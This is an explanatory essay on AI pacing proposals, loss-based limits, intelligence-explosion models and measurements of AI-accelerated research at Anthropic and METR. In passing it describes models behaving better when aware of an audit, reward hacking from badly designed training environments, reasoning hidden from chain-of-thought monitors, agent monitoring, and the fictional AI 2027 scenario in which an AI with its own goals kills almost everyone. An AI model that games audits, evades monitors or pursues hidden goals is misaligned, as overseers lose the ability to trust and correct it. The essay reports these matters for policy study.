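Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute the loss. Take a text the model has not seen, look up the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average over all N tokens:

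loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

OpenAI measured how well its models predicted code from its own codebase. 机器之心 gives a loss of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026, where a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Those losses mean that the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40% and 48%, respectively, so a seemingly small gain in prediction separates models of very different ability.

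Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for that is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. By 机器之心's account of his case, loss sums up broad ability in one number, does not reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and can give warning of capabilities nobody is testing for yet. Developers can also measure it before the reinforcement learning that may introduce new dangers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he hoped the field could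 agree on common limits.

There may be little time to agree on them. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the older rate, it would take roughly seventeen months to reach 0.70 and well over two years to reach 0.68. The acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text, but Mowshowitz himself doubts that the measurement explains the acceleration.

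Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published his own company's loss figures in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it does not capture reinforcement learning. The table shows the figures he relies on, as reported by 机器之心 and Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

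| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason with large amounts of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of, say, 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A low loss therefore shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss can be capable too.

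Loss is still informative about capability. Between Fable 5, released in June 2026, and Anthropic's strongest internal model of November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the capability score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Neighbouring models can rank differently on the two measures, though. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a slightly lower capability score (175.8 against 177.4).

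### How companies could get round a limit

Kaplan also worries that a company could game its loss figure. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the company could make the figure look worse without losing business. As 机器之心 describes the argument, the company might change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective, and still get an equally strong model after reinforcement learning. Making a capability score look worse is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

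*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could game such a limit. The company could train a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing Z, and its loss would be infinite because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Auditors would catch that trick at once, but they might struggle to agree on whether a subtler change was cheating or ordinary research.

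Companies also divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the second model's loss per token is 23% lower. This problem looks solvable. Evaluators could measure loss per character instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

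More seriously, Kaplan expects that a cap on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and intense training in a badly designed one can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated alignment audits, where a lower score is better, its four latest models did better the stronger their pretraining was, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may simply have behaved better for the audit.

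Stronger pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the monitoring models will improve too. Pachocki and Kaplan are therefore weighing two risks that nobody has measured well, and capping only one stage of training would encourage companies to rely more on the other.

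Larsen and colleagues also describe a problem they call overhang. Under a cap, researchers can keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If somebody steals those discoveries or a company abandons the agreement, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without a cap. Larsen and colleagues therefore want limits on algorithmic research too, much as Christiano does. They still support loss limits, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and companies could extend a first agreement later.

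Instead of a single number, Kaplan wants companies to track a model's capability after all training, its results on tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. They would still use loss as an early warning. According to Faisal, he would have embedded auditors check the figures for models that outsiders cannot access. Using several measures would be harder to game but also harder to turn into a simple rule, since some can show that a company has reached the limit while others do not.

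### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he does not think the head of the company winning the race should write the rules for it. In his view, the September plan would make competitors adopt practices that Anthropic already follows, and Anthropic could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. He observes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone taking the company public. Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion.

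Karpf mainly objects to embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors have a government and the threat of heavy fines behind them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He expects an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk to apply to join them before long. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed as a check on its client Enron.

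Part 2 answers some of this. It says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company that defects can put the public at risk. It would let the government block models, but Anthropic would still help to shape the law, so some conflict of interest would remain. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of the companies and national governments. The assembly would have no obvious stake in the outcome, but somebody would still have to enforce its decision.

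Amodei's commercial motive is hard to judge from outside. A company in the lead gains if everyone must slow down, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Part 2. Anthropic also has an internal model well ahead of anything it sells, which makes a six-week delay easier to bear. But Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice, and holding back new models loses sales. His motives are a good reason to prefer rules that outsiders can enforce, though they don't settle whether he is right about the danger.

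Mowshowitz instead objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that others will copy its safety practices. Leading also pushes them to build more capable AI sooner, and he considers the practices so far from adequate that spreading them doesn't justify the speedup.

### China and the cost of waiting

Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Parekh, he says the US lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If the whole US industry copied Anthropic's six-week delay, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a delay of a year or more would use up all of it.

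Amodei wants to slow China down as well. Stanton reports that he would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, protect model weights from theft, and stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. If these controls worked, the United States could slow down without losing its lead. But they would also make it harder to win China's cooperation, which his plan requires. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

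Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that the lead matters as much as Amodei assumes. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also count. He also sees no reason to assume that the US government would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

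The strongest moral objection to slowing down is that people will suffer while they wait. Amodei feels this himself, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay could lead to millions more deaths.

Whether a delay is worth it depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose AI's benefits would last H years and a delay would take away D of them. Counting only those benefits, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing them all by more than D/H. If the benefits would last 50 years, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by more than two percentage points. Someone who shares Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds of a takeover will easily accept that it could, but someone who puts the total risk at 1% will not, since no delay can remove more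 risk than there is. Short delays may also postpone fewer benefits than they seem to, because clinical trials take years however quickly AI suggests a drug, and hospitals can keep adopting existing models.

### How likely a delay is

Political support is uneven. Parekh writes that the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed Amodei's September proposal within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed and "Washington called it a hoax". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority, but a public affairs professor who spoke to Stanton expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

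In December 2026, a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, through voluntary or compulsory measures, would delay by a year or more the arrival of AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*). Some of the forecasters thought existing measures might already have caused a one-month delay.

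The forecasters' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year one ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would make a deal. Combined with the panel's 19% chance of a one-year delay, those estimates imply a 3% to 15% chance that pacing delays such AI by two years. Several forecasters expected long delays to require government action, which a catastrophe caused by AI would make more likely. Federal action would be more effective than state laws, but it needs either the president's support or a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress.

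Four forecasters put the chance that governments would compel a delay of at least one month at 25 to 30%, and four others put it at 55 to 70%. The lower group tended to expect highly capable AI sooner, which leaves less time to pass a law. People who think a slowdown is most urgent may therefore have the least reason to expect governments to impose one.

Oscar combined the panel's answers into a mean delay of about eight months and a median of about four. A few long delays raise the mean. At the fastest measured rate, capability doubles in four months, so a four-month delay that fell entirely while a law was being prepared would halve the capability the law had to deal with. But Oscar also suggests that the forecasters may have underrated the possibility that a short pause gives people time to coordinate and legislate a longer one.

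## The case that progress will not stay gradual

Amodei wants companies to wait before they use one frontier model to build the next. He fears a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. If the loop is strong enough, a doubling time measured this year will be wrong next year, and any law or training programme that relies on it will be out of date. In the strong version, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and within a few years progress is many times faster than when people did the work. The idea is sixty years old, but AI companies published little data on it until 2026.

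### From Good to AI 2027

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

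His argument leaves out how hard each improvement is to find. A machine twice as good at design will not improve any faster if the next improvement is four times as hard to find. Yudkowsky took up this problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), asking how much an AI would gain from the thinking it puts into improving itself. Part of his evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, and he argued that natural selection would not have favoured this if better brains had brought sharply diminishing returns. But evolution works very differently from an AI company, so this is weak evidence about the returns such a company would get.

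Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, turned the argument into a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its main steps are:

1. In early 2026 OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-1 in its own research, and its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI.
2. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace. Chinese spies steal it a month later.
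3. In March 2027 Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper. Algorithms now improve four times as fast.
4. By September 2027 Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.
5. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals evidence that Agent-4 has goals of its own. Executives and officials have to decide whether to stop using it or stay ahead of China.

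The story then splits into two endings. In one, they carry on, and by 2030 a later system has killed almost everyone. In the other, they slow down, shut off Agent-4 and build a successor whose reasoning people can read.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had described the same milestones to a journalist. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that he expected the superhuman coder in early 2027 "if current trends hold". His co-author Eli Lifland told Lawfare's podcast that such a coder would matter because it would make research significantly more productive.

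AI 2027 does allow for bottlenecks. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 top programmers thinking at 30 times human speed. This only quadruples the pace of research, because coding is just one part of the work and the company has a limited number of chips for experiments. Even so, only six months pass between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, about half the time it might take to revise a safety standard.

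### How strong the loop has to be

A feedback loop does not always speed up. Savings that earn 5% compound interest a year take about 14 years to double, however large the balance. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* starts from the general question of when a feedback loop leads to accelerating growth.

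Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, apply the question to software, meaning everything that makes AI better without adding chips, such as algorithms, training data and the programs that let a model use tools. Better chips require new designs and factories, which take years, but a company can use a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it.

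The answer depends on r, the number of times software doubles in quality each time cumulative research (all the research done so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as good. If r is 0.5, cumulative research must double twice to make software twice as good.

Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month. There are then two opposing effects. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the research also goes twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore

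2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1, the two effects cancel and software improves at a steady exponential rate. At r = 1.2, the formula gives 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.7, it gives 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Growth in software quality over a three-year law |
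|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years | 14-fold |
| 1 | the same | 5 years | 64-fold |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years 2 months | about 590-fold |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1 year 8 months | reaches any physical limit first |

In the bottom row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 21 months. That is impossible, so software must eventually reach a limit and r must fall.

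Even a feedback loop that slows down can cause trouble, because automating research may suddenly speed up progress at the start. Suppose AI takes over research, progress immediately becomes eight times faster, and r is only 0.7. The first doubling takes about three weeks instead of six months. Each later doubling takes longer, and progress is back to its old pace after seven doublings in total. Software is then 128 times as good after about 15 months, an improvement that would have taken three and a half years at the old pace.

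### What r might be

Two Forethought papers, Eth and Davidson's and the follow-up *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Besiroglu's team studied narrow fields where they could measure both research effort and results, and estimated r at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, 1.4 for computer vision, and 3.5 for programs that solve large logic puzzles. The estimates vary widely, and none of these fields is much like building a frontier model. Eth and Davidson conclude only that the loop could overcome diminishing returns.

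The follow-up paper uses a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. It also assumes that full automation of AI research would make progress 2 to 32 times faster at first, and that software could then improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before reaching its limits, or roughly 20 to 53 doublings. It holds the number of chips constant. The researchers drew values at random from these ranges, ran the model many times and counted the outcomes. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives these results:

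| Amount of AI progress, at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These probabilities describe what happens after AI can do all AI research, so they don't indicate when that will be. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that its formal presentation would lead readers to mistake crude guesses for evidence, which is a fair criticism. The paper gives a 60% chance that progress accelerates, but that figure follows almost directly from the range it assumes for r. A range of 0.3 to 2.7 would have given about 45%. The model is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for predicting what will happen.

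### What could hold the loop back

The most serious objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI that thinks faster does not produce more chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple formula in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the labour then speeds up research by only about 41%. With this formula in the r model, r has to exceed 2, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last.

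Eth and Davidson acknowledge this bottleneck but think there are ways round it. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If an improvement halves the computing power for a training run, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the bar moves back towards 1. This works best for ideas that researchers can test on small models. Other ideas can only be judged at the scale of a frontier model, and those experiments still need a lot of computing power because frontier models keep getting larger.

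Eth and Davidson note that training a system from scratch takes months, so a company that had to do so for every improvement could not go through many generations in a year. But a company can also improve an existing model by training it further or giving it better tools, and it can shorten a training run by accepting a somewhat weaker model.

Another objection is that some tasks will be hard to automate, and the slowest task will limit the overall speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the other 5% at their usual speed, the whole job goes at most 20 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote so much code at Anthropic that human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic has since given part of the reviewing to Claude.

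The hardest task to hand over to AI may be deciding what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals. To test whether they were closing, the company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers. It rated Claude's suggestion better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These results show that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had gone wrong.

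In another experiment, Anthropic tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

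Anthropic adds that paradigm-shifting ideas in AI research arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. AI can therefore greatly speed up research before it can do all of the work. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

People also object that the need for real-world data will slow AI progress. A model can learn programming by running its code and seeing whether it works, but it takes much longer to find out whether a drug prevents strokes or a new school curriculum helps children. This is a good reason to expect uneven progress, but it doesn't stop AI from starting to speed up its own development, because most AI research happens on computers and produces results in hours or days. An intelligence explosion would probably affect programming and hacking well before medicine. Software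 security teams respond faster than most institutions, but they would also face the problem first.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

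Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The test gives a clear result because its goal is fixed, but real research rarely has a goal this precise or a score that a computer can check.

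Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes measurements that other developers could copy. They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research.

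*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it entirely on its own. The r model assumes that AI does all the research, and Anthropic was still some way from that.

Oversight of agents was nearly all automatic. On Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform alone, about 30,000 agents were active at once. Monitors checked every action agents took and blocked about one in 50,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week. Checking every action is reassuring only if the monitors can detect bad behaviour. 박정환 notes that to test this, outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch known misbehaviour, and independent teams would need to try to get past them.

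During one week in July, safety work received 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research and development, and 12% of the computing power spent on the part led by AI. These shares depend heavily on what a company counts as safety, and a single week may not be typical. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

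### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of the change was due to AI. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the team neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models themselves.

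Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that a computer can grade. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that, on benchmarks, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before that.

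The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But as Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, such as different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

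When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may have tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic did.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

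Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since competitors would want a guide to faster AI research. But the redactions mean that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR said would be ideal. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

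METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work. METR added that companies might give it less access in future if it criticises their redactions.

The findings are still more trustworthy than Anthropic's alone, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and some of those conclusions were unwelcome to Anthropic. In August Anthropic wrote in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, calculated that one of the main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR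 agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

### A loop or a one-time gain

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. If computing power and better software each used to account for half of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software accounted for two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. In her formula, labour is only half of what goes into better software, so she squares those numbers to get four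 to nine.

She then adds an allowance for diminishing returns and gets about ten times. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about twelve times faster. The two figures are close, but they are not strong evidence for each other, because one comes from a very simple formula and the other from emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It had warned in May that an earlier Anthropic survey revealed little about overall risk, partly because people have trouble estimating their own speed-up.

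It matters a great deal to institutions whether the pace of progress has doubled once or will keep rising. If good coding agents doubled Anthropic's pace in late 2025 and nothing has changed since, the company would have made two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in the following twelve months. METR found about that much, but a feedback loop in its early stages could have produced the same total. By October 2027, Anthropic should have made about another two years' worth of progress if the gain happened only once, and noticeably more if the loop is feeding itself.

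Cotra already sees signs of a loop. When researchers work faster, they use up the easy ideas sooner, so staying at double the old pace takes more and more labour. She assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, and concludes that the extra labour must come from AI. This argument is weaker if hiring contributed as much as one of METR's interviewees thought.

The unreleased Anthropic models that METR included also make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that people who looked only at public models could argue this. The unreleased models suggest that the faster pace has lasted, but they don't show that it is still increasing.

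*METR Time Horizons* had earlier argued that the speed-up was temporary, and expected growth in the length of tasks that AI can do to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies were making quick gains by devoting a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and would eventually be unable to raise that share further. METR's finding about training compute does not fully rule this out, because a company can shift computing power from one stage of training to another without using more in total. METR saw data on both stages, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether it ruled out this explanation.

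The evidence therefore shows that AI is speeding up its own development, but not that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That makes compounding acceleration a serious possibility, and Cotra warns that if it happens, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a somewhat longer timeline in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

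Even a one-time gain would leave institutions with less time. With a 7-month doubling time, a rule that can tolerate a fourfold increase stays adequate for 14 months. Doubling the pace would cut that to 7. Outsiders may also learn about the change late. METR published its doubts about the July models in November, after more than half of those 7 months had passed.

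## How fast AI capabilities have been improving

Researchers mostly use two measures of how quickly AI is improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, and METR's time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models, and it can only compare models whose ability roughly matches its difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one will both score 0%. Nearly perfect models are just as hard to tell apart. Most benchmarks therefore stop being useful too soon to show a long trend.

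Ho and colleagues get round this by linking benchmarks through the models that took several of them. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since they can compare two players who have never met if both have played some of the same opponents. The method gives each model an ability A, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as ability grows. A computer finds the values of ability, difficulty and slope that best fit all the known scores. The method does not assume that ability improves with time or computing power, so a steady trend in the results comes from the scores.

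Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index built on nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Like degrees Celsius, the points measure only differences, so a model with 174 points is not 16% better than one with 150.

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch calculated the 14-point rate by fitting a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. The table compares some record holders with that line, which Epoch extended to cover the last row.

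| Model | Released | Score | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend line. Epoch's 90% range for a new record holder in early November was about 164 to 174, so the result was surprising but not impossible. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call it "just one data point". They also report that Epoch had just changed its scoring method, but this moved strong models' scores by only about one point on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later, which makes a fluke less likely. The record rose almost twice as fast as the trend from June to November, but five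 months is too short to establish a new rate.

The date of the earlier acceleration is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put it in April 2024, before the first reasoning models, and estimated that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The acceleration itself is better established. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* prepared the data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions each time. One of the four corrects for companies now releasing models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is.

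### METR's time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. One of the harder tasks, as Understanding AI describes it, is to speed up a program for testing stock trades by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips. It takes a human programmer about eight hours. METR pays people extra for speed and success, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long.

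Models usually do worse on longer tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Both figures describe how long the tasks take people, and a model may finish them much sooner.

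In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The gap is large because the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. An employer who can check the work and try again may care most about the 50% figure, while a hospital would want a success rate well above 80%.

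In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks and found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days. But the recent pace is faster. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 4 minutes and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled every four and a half months on average, and the 80% horizon doubled every five months.

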